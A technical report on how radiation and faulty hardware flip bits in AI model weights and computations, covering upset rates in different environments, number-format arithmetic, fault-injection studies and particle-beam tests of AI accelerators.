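# Reliability of AI Systems in Space, Aircraft and Edge Devices: Silent Corruption of Model Weights

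## Soft errors, silent corruption and where AI runs outside data centres

A trained AI model consists of a large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a fixed sequence of arithmetic that combines them with an input. Training sets the weights, and inference (running the trained model on a new input) only reads them. A small image classifier may have a few million weights and a large language model hundreds of billions, each stored in hardware as a number of bits, commonly 8, 16 or 32. If one of those bits changes, the machine usually keeps running, but with a slightly different model from the one that was trained and tested.

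Developers train large models in data centres, but many models run elsewhere. Satellites sort images on board before sending them to the ground, cars detect pedestrians, and drones, cameras and factory sensors run small models. Engineers call these machines edge devices because they run models where the data is collected. They may have to withstand heat, vibration or strong radiation, often with limited power and no technician within reach.

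### A weight on its way to the arithmetic

A satellite may run a model that detects pictures showing only cloud, so that it doesn't have to transmit them. While the computer is off, the model's weights are stored in flash memory, as electric charge on insulated parts of transistors. At start-up the processor copies all the weights into working memory, usually DRAM, where each bit is held in a tiny capacitor that is recharged many times a second. For each picture, the chip then loads the weights in blocks into its own small, fast memories, called SRAM, where a loop of transistors holds each bit for as long as the power is on. Each weight then moves into a register beside an arithmetic unit, which multiplies it by a number derived from the picture and adds the product to a running sum. The model uses millions of these sums to produce a single score for "cloud".

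How long a wrong bit lasts depends on where along this route it arose. A flipped bit in flash is loaded again at every restart. In DRAM it affects every picture until the computer reloads the weights, and in on-chip SRAM it lasts only until the next block overwrites it. A transient error in the arithmetic unit affects only one calculation.

Reliability engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures. A fault is the physical cause, such as a proton crossing the satellite's memory. An error is the wrong internal state that results, such as one bit of a weight reading 1 instead of 0. A failure is the wrong service delivered to users. It occurs if the error moves the cloud score across its threshold and the satellite deletes a clear picture of a flood that people on the ground should have received. An error does not always cause a failure, because the score may only move from 0.93 to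 0.92, leaving the picture's label unchanged.

### How a particle flips a bit

An SRAM cell contains two small inverting circuits connected in a loop, which keeps one side at a high voltage and the other at a low one. A charged particle passing through the silicon knocks electrons loose along its track, roughly one for every 3.6 electronvolts of energy it loses. Neutrons have no charge, so they act indirectly, by hitting atomic nuclei in the chip and producing charged fragments that knock electrons loose.

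If the track runs close to a transistor that is switched off, the electric field there sweeps the freed charge into the cell, which pulls the voltage on that side towards the opposite value. The circuit that holds this side supplies current to restore the voltage, while the disturbed voltage begins to switch the other side. The cell recovers if the voltage is restored before the other side switches. If the cell collects enough charge, the other side switches first and the loop settles into the opposite state, which is just as stable as the old one.

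The smallest collected charge that flips the cell is its critical charge, which roughly equals the capacitance of the struck point times the supply voltage. For an illustrative cell with a capacitance of one femtofarad at one volt, the critical charge is one femtocoulomb, or about 6,200 electrons. A particle frees that many electrons by losing about 22,000 electronvolts. Smaller transistors and lower voltages reduce the critical charge, although a smaller cell is also less likely to be hit. Dyer and three colleagues (2018) note in *Extreme Atmospheric Radiation Environments & Single Event Effects* that in chips with features below 65 nanometres, even slowing protons, electrons and muons begin to matter through direct ionisation.

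Engineers call such a flip a single-event upset (SEU). It is a soft error, meaning a wrong value that leaves no lasting damage and can be corrected by rewriting or restarting. Sometimes one particle flips several neighbouring cells. In a 1996 Saab flight experiment, 2 per cent of the upsets in a 4-megabit SRAM were of this kind, according to *Space weather radiation impacts and mitigation for aircraft*, a 2026 slide deck by Dyer, Ryden and colleagues. These multiple flips matter because the most common error-correcting codes (ECC), which store extra bits so that hardware can repair a flipped one, can correct only one wrong bit per word.

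Particles can also stop a chip, destroy it or gradually degrade it. In a functional interrupt, a strike on a control circuit, such as the one that sequences memory accesses, stops the chip from working until it is reset. In latch-up, a strike opens an unintended path between the power supply and ground. The path keeps conducting until the power is cut, and the current can destroy the part. Dyer's 2018 paper estimates that one 4-megabit SRAM, apparently used in some aircraft equipment, would latch up about once per hundred chip-hours in the largest solar storm on record. Accumulated dose is the combined effect of many particles. Over years, radiation traps charge in the insulating layers and shifts the voltages at which transistors switch, until the part leaks current, slows or stops. The result may be a permanent fault, such as a memory bit stuck at 1, which rewriting the correct weight can't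 fix.

Many bit errors have causes other than radiation. Designers of battery-powered devices are tempted to lower the supply voltage, but if it is too low, a circuit may not finish switching before the next clock tick. Heat makes DRAM capacitors lose their charge faster. Transistors and wiring age, and some chips leave the factory with defects too slight for the tests to find. An attacker can also flip chosen bits.

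### Crashes, detected errors and silent corruption

*SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of faulty graphics processors (GPUs) at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, distinguishes three possible effects of a wrong value. In a crash, the program ends abnormally. In a detected unrecoverable error, hardware or software notices the problem and stops the job. In both cases, the operator knows at once that something is wrong. In silent data corruption, the machine delivers a wrong result with no crash, alarm or error report.

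Silent corruption can later cause a crash that misleads engineers about its source. In one incident that Zheng and colleagues describe, a defective GPU wrote wrong values while a program was assigning pieces of text to parts of a model. The program kept running until, some lines later, it stopped because two tables no longer matched in size. The engineers suspected the code at that line, which was correct.

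### Cross section, FIT and the rates in different places

Engineers measure a part's sensitivity to radiation by putting it in a particle beam and counting the events the beam causes. The cross section is the number of events divided by the number of particles delivered per square centimetre, σ = N / Φ, so it has units of area. Multiplying the cross section by the particle flux in an environment gives the expected event rate there. For parts on the ground, this rate is usually given in FIT (failures in time), where one FIT is one failure per billion device-hours.

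Figures in Dyer's 2018 paper allow a rough estimate of how often neutrons upset a gigabyte of SRAM at sea level. The paper uses a cross section of 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ cm² per bit, so a gigabyte, with 8 × 10⁹ bits, has a total cross section of 4 × 10⁻⁴ cm². For the storm of February 1956, it calculates a sea-level flux at London's latitude of 520 neutrons per square centimetre per hour above 10 million electronvolts. A neutron monitor at Leeds read about 47 times its normal rate during the storm, which suggests an ordinary flux of roughly 11 neutrons per square centimetre per hour. This is rough because a neutron monitor and a memory cell do not respond to the same mix of energies. Multiplying the ordinary flux by the total cross section gives 0.0044 upsets per hour, which is one every nine or ten days, or about 4.4 million FIT for the gigabyte.

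At cruising altitude there is far less air overhead to absorb the particles. The Saab experiment recorded one upset per 200 flight hours in its 4-megabit memory, which scales to about 10 per hour per gigabyte. Solar storms can raise the rate further. On 11 November 2025, a strong flare sent particles deep enough into the atmosphere to raise radiation at ground level, and within an hour the British and Dutch weather services began launching balloons carrying Surrey Space Centre sensors. The University of Surrey's *World-first UK space weather probes capture biggest solar radiation spike* (2025) reports that radiation at 40,000 feet briefly reached almost ten times its normal level, the highest since 2006, and estimates that upsets in aircraft memory could have peaked at around 60 per hour per gigabyte.

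Nobody counted those 60 upsets in an aircraft. The figure is the team's estimate, the announcement does not say what type of memory it assumes, and the balloon from Lerwick in Shetland reached 40,000 feet only after the event had decayed by a factor of four, as the slides by Dyer and colleagues record. Still, it fits its neighbours. A tenth of 60 is close to the quiet-weather rate from the Saab flights. The slides also propose a hazard scale on which a storm with 1 per cent of the 1956 intensity causes 42 upsets per gigabyte-hour at altitude and one with 10 per cent causes 418, and the team puts the November storm at about 2 per cent. (The storm came twelve days after the JetBlue flight that led to the grounding of Airbus A320s, so it cannot have caused that incident.)

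| Place and conditions | Upsets per gigabyte-hour | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Sea level, ordinary conditions | about 0.004 | arithmetic from the fluxes in Dyer |
| Sea level, storm like that of 1956 | 2.7 | calculation, Dyer and colleagues |
| Cruising altitude, ordinary conditions | about 10 | flight measurement on one chip type, scaled up |
| Cruising altitude, peak of 11 November 2025 | about 60 | estimate, University of Surrey |
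| 40,000 feet at high latitude, storm like that of 1956 | 2,520 to 4,176 | calculations, Dyer; Dyer and colleagues |
| High orbit, storm like that of 1956 | above 4,000 | arithmetic from a proton flux in Dyer and colleagues |

Apart from the Saab measurement, every rate here goes back to one research group. The rates count raw bit flips, before any error correction, and where the basis specifies a memory type, it is SRAM. A model large enough to fill a gigabyte would normally sit in DRAM, which usually has a lower cross section per bit. Even among SRAMs, Dyer's 2018 paper mentions tested devices about ten times worse than its example. The table is much more useful for comparing places than for predicting how many flips a particular computer will have.

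The rate of upsets in space depends on the orbit. The Earth's magnetic field deflects particles whose momentum is too small for their charge, and this protection is strong near the equator and almost absent near the poles. A satellite in low Earth orbit above the equator is therefore well protected, while one that passes over the poles loses almost all of this protection twice per orbit. Most low orbits also cross a region over the South Atlantic where the inner radiation belt dips towards the Earth and upsets are concentrated. Higher orbits are largely outside the magnetic field's protection, and some pass through the radiation belts.

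The last row of the table shows the effect of a storm there. The hazard scale assigns a 1956-sized event a flux of 240 protons above 500 million electronvolts per square centimetre, second and steradian. If they arrive from all directions, about 11 million protons cross each square centimetre per hour, which would cause over 4,000 upsets per gigabyte-hour in the same example memory. This is a lower bound because it excludes the more numerous protons of lower energy. It also excludes heavy ions, which the atmosphere mostly breaks up before they reach an aircraft but which strike a spacecraft directly. Spacecraft engineers measure a part's heavy-ion cross section separately, then calculate its upset rate for the spacecraft's orbit.

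### What data centres have, and what goes wrong there anyway

A data centre gives its chips steady power, cooling and the shielding of the full atmosphere. Its processors have ECC on their main memories. Above all, it has spare machines. In Meta's Prometheus cluster in Ohio, 64 of every 72 linked accelerators (the chips that do the model's arithmetic) work at any moment and the other eight stand by to take over, according to ServerNews' *Десятки тысяч ускорителей NVIDIA простаивают в суперкластере Meta, ожидая отказа рабочих чипов*, a Russian account of reports by Meta and The Register. With this and other measures, Meta cut interruptions over a year from about 1,000 a day per 8,000 accelerators to about 11. Most of those interruptions are not silent, but the arrangement shows how easily a data centre can replace a suspect chip, whereas a satellite or a car usually has no such reserve.

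Operators nevertheless report silent corruption regularly, and nearly all of these reports come from training runs, where thousands of chips work on one model for weeks. Meta attributed six interruptions to silent corruption during 54 days of training Llama 3 on about 16,000 GPUs, and Google estimated one event every week or two while training Gemini. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) cites both figures. Meta's newest account, *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026), lists silent corruption among the failure modes its engineers had to resolve when adding a second vendor's GPUs to the fleet, but gives no count.

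The firmest rate of silent corruption comes from ByteDance. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that checks selected calculations during training and repeats any that look suspicious to compare the results. Over 35 million GPU-hours, it found 18 incidents and 13 faulty GPUs while slowing training by 0.86 per cent. That is about 514 FIT (failures per billion hours) per GPU. The Llama 3 figures give roughly 290, so the two companies' rates are within a factor of two despite their different methods. Both are lower bounds because they exclude corruption that every check missed. At 514 FIT, a single GPU would average more than two centuries between incidents, and a cluster of 10,000 would average one about every eight days.

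The wrong values in these incidents arose in the arithmetic circuits, which ECC on the memory does not cover, and cosmic rays did not cause them. Lei and colleagues traced every one to a permanent fault that recurred on the same device, and Zheng and colleagues rule out memory as the source in their cases because ECC protects it. In an engineering post on AI hardware reliability, Meta (2025) puts silent corruption at about one fault per thousand devices, compared with one per million for the soft errors of earlier years. Meta gives no time period for either figure, so we can compare them but cannot treat them as rates over time. During training, these errors can also corrupt the model, because the results of the arithmetic update the weights. ByteDance's engineers found runs that kept going while saving corrupted copies of the model.

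Tests before deployment caught only a quarter of the confirmed cases that Zheng and colleagues followed, and 40 per cent surfaced about a year into service. The chip's vendor suspects that heavy use slowly changes the electrical resistance of the circuits. Error counters, temperature readings and clock speeds looked the same on defective and healthy GPUs. Some devices got the affected calculation wrong every time they repeated it, others about once in a hundred million attempts, and the errors often occurred only for certain input values.

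The two ByteDance papers give different figures for how well standard tests find defective GPUs. Zheng and colleagues write that synthetic tests miss more than 60 per cent of them, while Lei and colleagues credit NVIDIA's diagnostic suite with finding about 70 per cent. The tests and the samples probably differ, but in both cases a substantial share goes undetected. Repeating the same calculation on a healthy GPU and comparing the results bit by bit identified the rest. Chips in cars and satellites also age over a working life of many years, and there is often no second, healthy chip to compare them with.

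## What a flipped bit does to a model's weights

A flipped bit may change a weight by a ten-millionth of its value or make it larger than all the model's other weights combined, depending on which bit flips. Upset rates don't reflect this difference, since every flip counts equally in them.

### The arithmetic of a single flip

Many models keep their weights in 32-bit floating point (FP32), which is scientific notation in base two. Bit 31 gives the sign S, bits 30 to 23 give an exponent E from 0 to 255, and bits 22 to 0 give a fraction F between 0 and 1:

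value = (−1)ˢ × 2ᴱ⁻¹²⁷ × (1 + F)

Two exponent values have special meanings. E = 0 marks zero and extremely small numbers. E = 255 marks infinity if the fraction is zero and NaN ("not a number") otherwise. Computers return NaN for undefined results such as zero divided by zero.

The exponent of 0.5 is 126, or 01111110 in binary. Flipping its top bit adds 128, which gives 254, and the weight becomes 2¹²⁷, about 1.7 × 10³⁸. The exponent of 1.0 is 127, so the same flip gives 255 and the weight becomes infinite. A weight of 1.5 has the same exponent as 1.0 but a non-zero fraction, so it becomes NaN.

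| Format | Flipped bit | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | lowest fraction bit (0) | 0.5 | 0.50000006 |
| FP32 | highest fraction bit (22) | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| FP32 | third exponent bit from the bottom (25) | 0.1 | 1.6 |
| FP32 | top exponent bit (30) | 0.5 | 1.7 × 10³⁸ |
| FP32 | top exponent bit (30) | 1.0 | infinity |
| FP32 | top exponent bit (30) | 3.0 | 5.9 × 10⁻³⁹ |
| FP32 | sign bit (31) | 0.5 | −0.5 |
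| FP16 | top exponent bit (14) | 0.5 | 32,768 |
| INT8 | lowest bit (0) | 3 | 2 |
| INT8 | sign bit (7) | 3 | −125 |

An FP32 number has a magnitude below 2 exactly when its top exponent bit, bit 30, is 0. Nearly all trained weights are in that range, so bit 30 is the only one of a weight's 32 bits that can make it enormous when flipped. Flipping any other bit leaves the magnitude below 2. The next most harmful flip is often in bit 25. In weights with magnitudes between 1/128 and 2, bits 29 to 26 are all 1, so flipping one of them shrinks the weight towards zero. Bit 25 is 0 in weights between 1/128 and 1/8, and flipping it multiplies the weight by 16.

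The 16-bit format FP16 has five exponent bits and subtracts 15 from the stored exponent, where FP32 subtracts 127. A weight of 0.5 therefore has a stored exponent of 14. Flipping the highest exponent bit raises it to 30, and the weight becomes 2¹⁵, or 32,768. BF16, another 16-bit format common in language models, keeps FP32's eight exponent bits and shortens the fraction, so the same flip turns 0.5 into 2¹²⁷, as it does in FP32.

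Devices with little memory often store weights as signed 8-bit integers (INT8), in which the top bit counts as −128 and the others as 64, 32 and so on down to 1. The number 3 is 00000011, and flipping the sign bit gives 10000011, or −125. The computer multiplies this integer by a scale, usually shared by a whole layer, to get the actual weight. With a scale of 0.01, the flip turns 0.03 into −1.25. The error is large, but INT8 has no infinity or NaN, and a single flip can't move a weight by more than 128 steps.

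### From a wrong weight to a wrong answer

The effect of the FP32 weight that went from 0.5 to 1.7 × 10³⁸ depends on the input it multiplies. If the input is 0, the product is still 0 and the error has no effect. (An infinite or NaN weight is worse, because multiplying either by 0 gives NaN.) An input of 0.6 gives a product of about 10³⁸, and adding thousands of ordinary products to it doesn't change it. An input of 2 gives a product above the largest FP32 number, 3.4 × 10³⁸, so the hardware returns infinity.

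The sum then goes through an activation function. ReLU, the usual choice in image models, replaces negative sums with 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged. A hugely negative sum therefore produces the same output as an ordinary inactive neuron, but a hugely positive one passes through at full size. An activation function that levels off would limit the error. The sigmoid's output, for example, always lies between 0 and 1, so it could be wrong by at most 1.

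Normalisation, which comes before or after the activation depending on the design, brings values back to a standard range. Batch normalisation, common in image models, uses a mean and variance fixed during training, so it does not adapt to a wrong value. Layer normalisation, common in language models, recomputes the mean and spread from the current values. In a row of 768 values, the width of the smallest GPT-2 model, a single giant value comes out as about 28 and all the others as about −0.04, provided that the giant value's square doesn't overflow. The other values are then almost identical, so nearly all the information in them is lost.

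The last step is the model's choice, usually the class with the highest score. Gutiérrez-Zaballa, Basterretxea and Echanobe (2024), in *Evaluating Single Event Upsets in Deep Neural Networks for Semantic Segmentation*, calculate how flips affect this step in a U-Net, a network that assigns every pixel of a driving scene to one of six classes. The last layer adds a constant, called a bias, to each class's score. If the top exponent bit of a bias flips, the model assigns that class to every pixel when the bias is positive and to none when it is negative. One class with a positive bias normally covers about 16 per cent of the pixels, so the flip makes the other 84 per cent wrong. Another class, with a negative bias, covers 4 per cent, and only those pixels become wrong. Averaged over the six biases, the predicted share of pixels that change class is 37 per cent, and the team measured 34 per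 cent when they injected the flips.

Engineers call a fault masked if it doesn't change the model's answer. Zero inputs and ReLU mask many faults, and so does max pooling, which keeps only the largest of several neighbouring values. 8-bit hardware also limits the effect of faults, because it sums products in 32 bits and then rounds and clips the total to 8 bits, so even an enormous error leaves a value of at most 127.

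Whether a flipped bit changes the output also depends on the margin between the best and second-best scores. Jonckers, Vinck and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults*, simulated such an 8-bit chip and flipped bits in its registers during inference. The registers that accumulate the 32-bit sums were the most vulnerable. When the chip ran LeNet, a small classifier, on handwritten digits, flips in those registers changed the class in at most about 2.5 per cent of cases. With nearly the same network on small colour photographs, the figure reached 30 per cent. The team attributes the difference mainly to accuracy, which was 98.6 per cent on the digits and 70.8 per cent on the photographs, so the top two scores for many photographs were already close before any bit flipped.

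Suppose a flipped weight in memory changes 2 per cent of the answers from a model that processes a camera's video at 30 frames a second. It will change the answers for about 2,160 frames an hour until something rewrites the weight. A transient error of the same severity, such as one in a register, has a 2 per cent chance of changing the answer for a single frame. The difference is smaller in language models, because each word they generate becomes part of the input for the next, so one transient error can alter the rest of an answer.

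### What fault-injection studies found

To measure the effect of a flipped bit, researchers record a trained model's answers, flip a bit on purpose, run the model again and compare. Li and colleagues did this in 2017 for image classifiers such as AlexNet, on a simulated accelerator. According to the summary of their results in *Fault injection analysis of Real NVP normalising flow model* (Greco, Cena and colleagues, 2025), high exponent bits were the most likely to cause silent corruption, flips from 0 to 1 did more harm than flips from 1 to 0, and number formats with a narrower range helped. In 2018, Reagen and colleagues published Ares, a fault injection tool, and reported that fault tolerance differed by orders of magnitude between models and types of layer.

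Later studies have supported the findings about exponent bits, but the advice on normalisation does not apply to every model. Li and colleagues recommended normalisation layers because they rescale a faulty value along with the correct values around it. However, later image models adopted batch normalisation with fixed constants, which can make the effect of a fault worse. Studies now also cover segmentation networks, 8-bit models for small devices and language models.

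*Reliability of Deep Neural Networks* (Ruospo, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments, first published in 2019, on LeNet and on Tiny YOLO, which finds and labels objects in photographs. The researchers held one weight bit at a time at 0 or 1, as a worn memory cell might, and tried between 7,000 and 9,600 such faults in each layer. For LeNet, they called a fault unsafe if the top answer changed or its confidence moved by more than 5 per cent. For Tiny YOLO, they looked for changes in the number, labels or positions of the objects. In a crowded scene of several horses, the damaged network detected one sheep. Every unsafe fault was in an exponent bit. The effects also depended on the photograph, and only seven photographs were tested.

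Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues injected 155,000 single-bit flips into the U-Net, which has 31 million parameters, and checked the pixels of ten test images. They made 1,550 flips in each group of parameters, enough to estimate an error rate to within 2.5 percentage points at 95 per cent confidence. The most sensitive parameters were the multipliers (γ) that batch normalisation uses to rescale each channel. If γ lies between 1 and 2, flipping the top exponent bit makes it NaN, and the NaN spreads until the whole output is wrong. If γ is 0.1, the same flip turns it into about 3 × 10³⁷, and the division that follows usually makes the result infinite.

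Developers often merge batch normalisation into the preceding layer to speed up inference. Merging removed these multipliers and eliminated the worst error rates. But it also raised many biases above 1, and flips in those biases then did more harm than before.

Greco and colleagues tested a model for detecting faults in a spacecraft's electrical power system. They flipped bits in 10 per cent of the values in every layer, so their results apply to heavy corruption rather than a single upset. They counted the samples that the model classified correctly before the flips but incorrectly afterwards. Flips below bit 20 had no effect, and the damage peaked at bit 25, as expected from the arithmetic for small weights. Most of the fatal faults came from bit 30, which was 0 in all the values and produced infinities or NaNs when flipped.

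In language models, too, the effect of a flip depends on which bit changes. In *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026) flipped bits in a GPU's registers while it ran six models with between 124 million and 3.2 billion parameters. These errors were transient and left the stored weights intact. They counted any change in the generated text as silent corruption. Flips of bit 30 caused it in up to 24 per cent of runs with GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 models, while flips in the low-order bits caused it in under 1 per cent. In one traced case, a value of 0.2 became 6.8 × 10³⁷, which matches the result of flipping the top exponent bit. The same flip in a stored weight would repeat the error at every word.

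Averaged over the six models, a single random flip led to a crash or a changed output in 21.7 per cent of runs, and eight flips did so in 85.6 per cent. If each flip independently had a 21.7 per cent chance of causing a failure, eight flips would cause one in 85.9 per cent of runs, so the flips seem to act separately. Most failures at eight flips were crashes, typically because a flip had corrupted a memory address. These crashes do not occur in studies that alter only weights. Nearly all this work also flips single bits, although tests in particle beams often find errors that affect several bits at once.

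### Formats, layers and model size

Bacellar, Chemudupati and colleagues (2026), in *From Arithmetic to Logic*, derive how strongly random flips disturb each number format. If every bit of a B-bit integer weight flips independently with a small probability p, the expected squared error is about p(4ᴮ − 1)/3. For INT8, the typical error per flip is 52 steps out of 256. In floating point, flipping exponent bit j (counting from 0) multiplies or divides the weight by 2 to the power 2ʲ. This factor is 16 for j = 2 and squares with each higher bit, reaching 65,536 for the top exponent bit of FP16 and about 3.4 × 10³⁸ for that of FP32.

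In tests on small networks trained for tasks such as recognising digits and spoken keywords, the accuracy of FP32 and FP16 models fell to chance when about one bit in 100,000 was wrong, while networks with one-bit weights remained usable up to about one in 1,000.

FP16 did no better than FP32, even though its worst errors are much smaller, partly because about the same number of flips hit a top exponent bit in both formats. A digit classifier with 256 hidden neurons has about 203,000 weights, or 6.5 million bits in FP32. At one wrong bit in 100,000, about 65 bits flip, and about two of them are top exponent bits. FP16 halves the total number of flips, but each weight still has one top exponent bit, so about two of those still flip. In FP16, such a flip can turn 0.5 into 32,768, which is evidently a large enough error to do as much damage as the larger ones in FP32.

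Networks that replace multiplication with small lookup tables did far better, losing only 2 per cent of their accuracy when a tenth of their bits were wrong. One wrong table entry affects only the inputs that point to it. But Bacellar and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that such networks can replace large image or language models.

INT8 models generally withstand bit flips better than floating-point ones, but they still store some values in more than 8 bits. A flip in a layer's shared scale, normally a floating-point number, distorts every weight in the layer. Such flips are rare. In a layer with a million 8-bit weights, a 32-bit scale and an 8-bit offset, only one random flip in 200,000 hits the scale or offset. Biases are a more common weakness because developers usually keep them as 32-bit integers. In the INT8 version of the U-Net, flips in weights had little effect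 outside the first layer, and nearly all the harm came from flips in biases. Flipping the sign bit of a bias in the last layer changed the class of 88 per cent of the pixels.

Sensitivity also depends on where the flip occurs in the network. The first layers are often sensitive because everything later depends on them, and so is the last layer, because little computation remains to mask an error. Chai and colleagues measured how often a wrong value in one component of the language models led to a wrong final output. The output layer, which scores each possible next word, was the most sensitive component in all six models, with an error rate of over 18 per cent in one of them. The rate for layer normalisation generally stayed below 2 per cent. In the deepest part of the U-Net, the weights are so small that almost no flip affects the output unless it produces a NaN.

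Debnath, Guha and colleagues (2026), in *RAPID-DNN*, measured how sensitive each layer of five image classifiers was to faults and took this into account when dividing the layers between two types of chip. Under injected faults, average accuracy was 9.81 percentage points higher than with a division that considered only speed and energy, but inference was 2.38 per cent slower.

The studies seem to disagree about whether larger models are more vulnerable to flipped bits. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues removed 99 per cent of the U-Net's parameters with almost no loss of accuracy, and found that a flip in the smaller version was more likely to do harm. Bacellar and colleagues found that large networks fail sooner. With one bit in 100,000 wrong, a digit classifier with 1,024 hidden neurons lost nearly 40 per cent of its accuracy, while one with 64 held up. They attribute this to errors adding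 up across a neuron's many inputs. But much of the difference could arise because the larger network has 16 times as many weights, and therefore more flips at the same error rate. It would have about eight flips in top exponent bits, compared with an average of half a flip in the smaller one.

The two results are compatible because one measures harm per flip and the other harm at a fixed rate of flips per bit. Radiation hits more bits in a larger memory, so a large model has more flips, each of which does less harm on average. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues make this point too, but their upset rates are a million times too high. At 20 FIT per megabit, they expect five upsets an hour in the full 8-bit model and a hundredth of that in the reduced one. The ratio is right, but the full model's 249 megabits would have about 5,000 upsets per billion hours, or one in 23 years.

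The evidence from language models is mixed on whether larger models withstand faults better. In each of the three families, the larger model had a lower overall rate of crashes and changed outputs per fault. But when Chai and colleagues measured performance on six tasks, the larger model degraded more in 11 of the 18 comparisons.

### Are neural networks naturally fault tolerant?

The idea that neural networks tolerate faults is older than today's large models. A network spreads its work over many weights, so no single weight should matter much. Ruospo and colleagues note that people have used this argument to justify leaving error correction out of cheap embedded devices, where the extra circuits use power and reduce speed.

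There is good evidence that models tolerate errors in their weights, as long as the errors are random and moderate in size. Nearly four in five single flips in the language models changed nothing. Greco and colleagues overwrote weights and biases with zeros or random noise, and performance began to fall only when they had altered about 0.8 per cent of the values. The full INT8 version of the U-Net also tolerated large numbers of random flips well, but the reduced version did not.

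The argument fails for very large errors. If a thousand products contribute to a sum and one is missing or slightly wrong, the other 999 still largely determine the result, but if that one is 10³⁸, the others have no influence. Using more weights does not help, because each extra floating-point weight adds another top exponent bit that can flip. In the U-Net, which has 31 million parameters, one flip in a γ was enough to ruin the whole output.

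A good result for one model does not carry over to the next. Ruospo and colleagues concluded from their experiments that engineers must analyse each network separately. They warn that even an update to the weights could change the result, so a retrained model would need a new assessment.

Yu and colleagues reported in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (2024) that, in some language models, setting one particular weight among billions to zero could destroy the model's ability to produce sensible text and reduce its accuracy on standard tests to guessing. They zeroed the weights directly rather than flipping bits, but some bit flips shrink a weight almost to zero. In FP32 and BF16, a weight with a magnitude between 1/128 and 2 has four exponent bits that would each make it at least 256 times smaller if flipped. Such a change would be harmless to the model in almost any weight except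 critical ones like those Yu and colleagues found.

A random particle is very unlikely to hit one of these critical weights. A model with 7 billion weights in BF16 has 112 billion bits. Only a few of them belong to critical weights, while 7 billion are top exponent bits, so the top exponent bits are a much greater danger when radiation or worn hardware causes the flip. An attacker who can choose which bit to flip could target a critical weight directly.

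## What happens to AI chips in particle beams

In a fault-injection study, the researcher decides which bits flip and how many. When a particle crosses a working chip, it may upset a stored weight, a partial sum or the circuit that schedules the work, and it is hard to predict how often each will happen. Engineers therefore run the chip in a particle beam and count the errors.

### From beam time to a failure rate

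A single small chip at sea level may go thousands of years between radiation errors, so researchers test chips in beams that deliver radiation much faster. At ChipIR, a facility near Didcot in England, the beam imitates atmospheric neutrons, and about 3.5 million of them cross each square centimetre per second. The usual reference flux, for New York City, is about 13 per square centimetre per hour, so the beam is roughly a billion times as intense. One minute in the beam equals 1,844 years of natural exposure.

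In *Vision Transformer Reliability Evaluation on the Coral Edge TPU*, Coelho, Bodmann and colleagues (2025) used this beam to test a two-watt accelerator that Google designed for small devices. (TPU stands for tensor processing unit, Google's name for its AI chips.) They aimed a beam three centimetres square at the chip, while a Raspberry Pi computer outside the beam sent the chip images and compared every output with a stored reference from a fault-free run. Because the neutrons struck only the chip, the team could attribute any difference to the chip. They counted crashes separately from silent corruptions, and called a silent corruption critical if it changed the predicted class and tolerable if it changed only the scores.

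Suppose a chip produces 100 silent corruptions in ten hours of this beam. The fluence, the total number of particles per square centimetre, is 3.5 × 10⁶ × 36,000, or 1.26 × 10¹¹. Dividing 100 by the fluence gives a cross section of 7.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ cm². Multiplying that by New York's 13 neutrons per square centimetre per hour gives about 10⁻⁸ errors per hour, or 10 FIT. The accuracy of this estimate depends on how closely the beam's mix of energies matches the natural one.

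The experiment took 266 hours of beam time. The paper equates this with 258 billion years of natural exposure, but "years" must be a mistake for "hours", since 1,844 years per minute of beam time gives about 29 million years, or 258 billion hours.

The models were vision transformers, which classify an image by cutting it into patches and relating every patch to every other. Silent corruption was much more common than crashes, partly because the driver software ran on the Raspberry Pi. A model with 16 attention heads (the units that relate the patches) had 5.3 times the silent-error rate of one with eight. Few errors changed the predicted class, and when one did, the correct class was still among the top five. Rech and Rech (2022), in *Reliability of Google's Tensor Processing Units for Embedded Applications*, had already found the same pattern of many but mostly slight errors when this chip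 ran older image models.

Whether an error changed a model's answer depended heavily on where it arose. The team ran parts of the models separately in the beam, recorded their corrupted outputs and then fed these into the full models. Errors were most frequent in the transformer layers, where they rarely changed the answer. The step that turns the picture into patches went wrong less often, but 15 per cent of its silent corruptions changed the predicted class in the smaller model and 20 per cent in the larger one.

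### Thirty-nine birds

An accelerator in a satellite or drone usually shares a board with a processor, an operating system and external memory, and a particle can upset any of them. *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator on a Zynq UltraScale+* (Memon, Graczyk and colleagues, 2026) reports proton tests of a complete board at a cyclotron in Kraków. The board's main chip combines ordinary processors with programmable logic, which is circuitry that a configuration file sets up for a particular job. Linux ran on the processors, an open-source accelerator called Tensil ran in the programmable logic, and 2 gigabytes of DRAM without ECC held the model.

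The ResNet-20 model classified ten small photographs of trucks, dogs, horses, ships, an aeroplane and a frog. It got all ten right before the beam came on. The team then ran it in blocks of 100 inferences, picking a photograph at random each time. At the start of each block, the software loaded the configuration, tested 10 megabytes of memory and read the board's voltages and currents. The 100 inferences took about 2.3 seconds, and then the software reloaded the configuration and the model. While the team was monitoring it, the board received 4.29 × 10¹⁰ protons per square centimetre, at energies of 20, 40 and 58 million electronvolts (MeV).

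The work stopped seven times. Restarting the program was enough in two cases, and four required a reboot or board reset. In the remaining case, Linux failed to boot until the team switched off the beam and cycled the power. A watchdog, which checks only that a program is still making progress, would detect all seven.

It would have missed the other two events. In one block at 58 MeV, the first 61 answers were correct and the next 39 were all "bird", although none of the ten photographs showed a bird. The program kept answering every 23 or 24 milliseconds and raised no exception. The Linux log contained no related message, the memory test before the inferences had passed, and the power readings were normal. Only a comparison with the known labels, which the team had added for the experiment, revealed the error. In the other event, at 40 MeV, a block finished with three wrong answers. The log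 did not preserve their order, so one, two or three upsets may have caused them.

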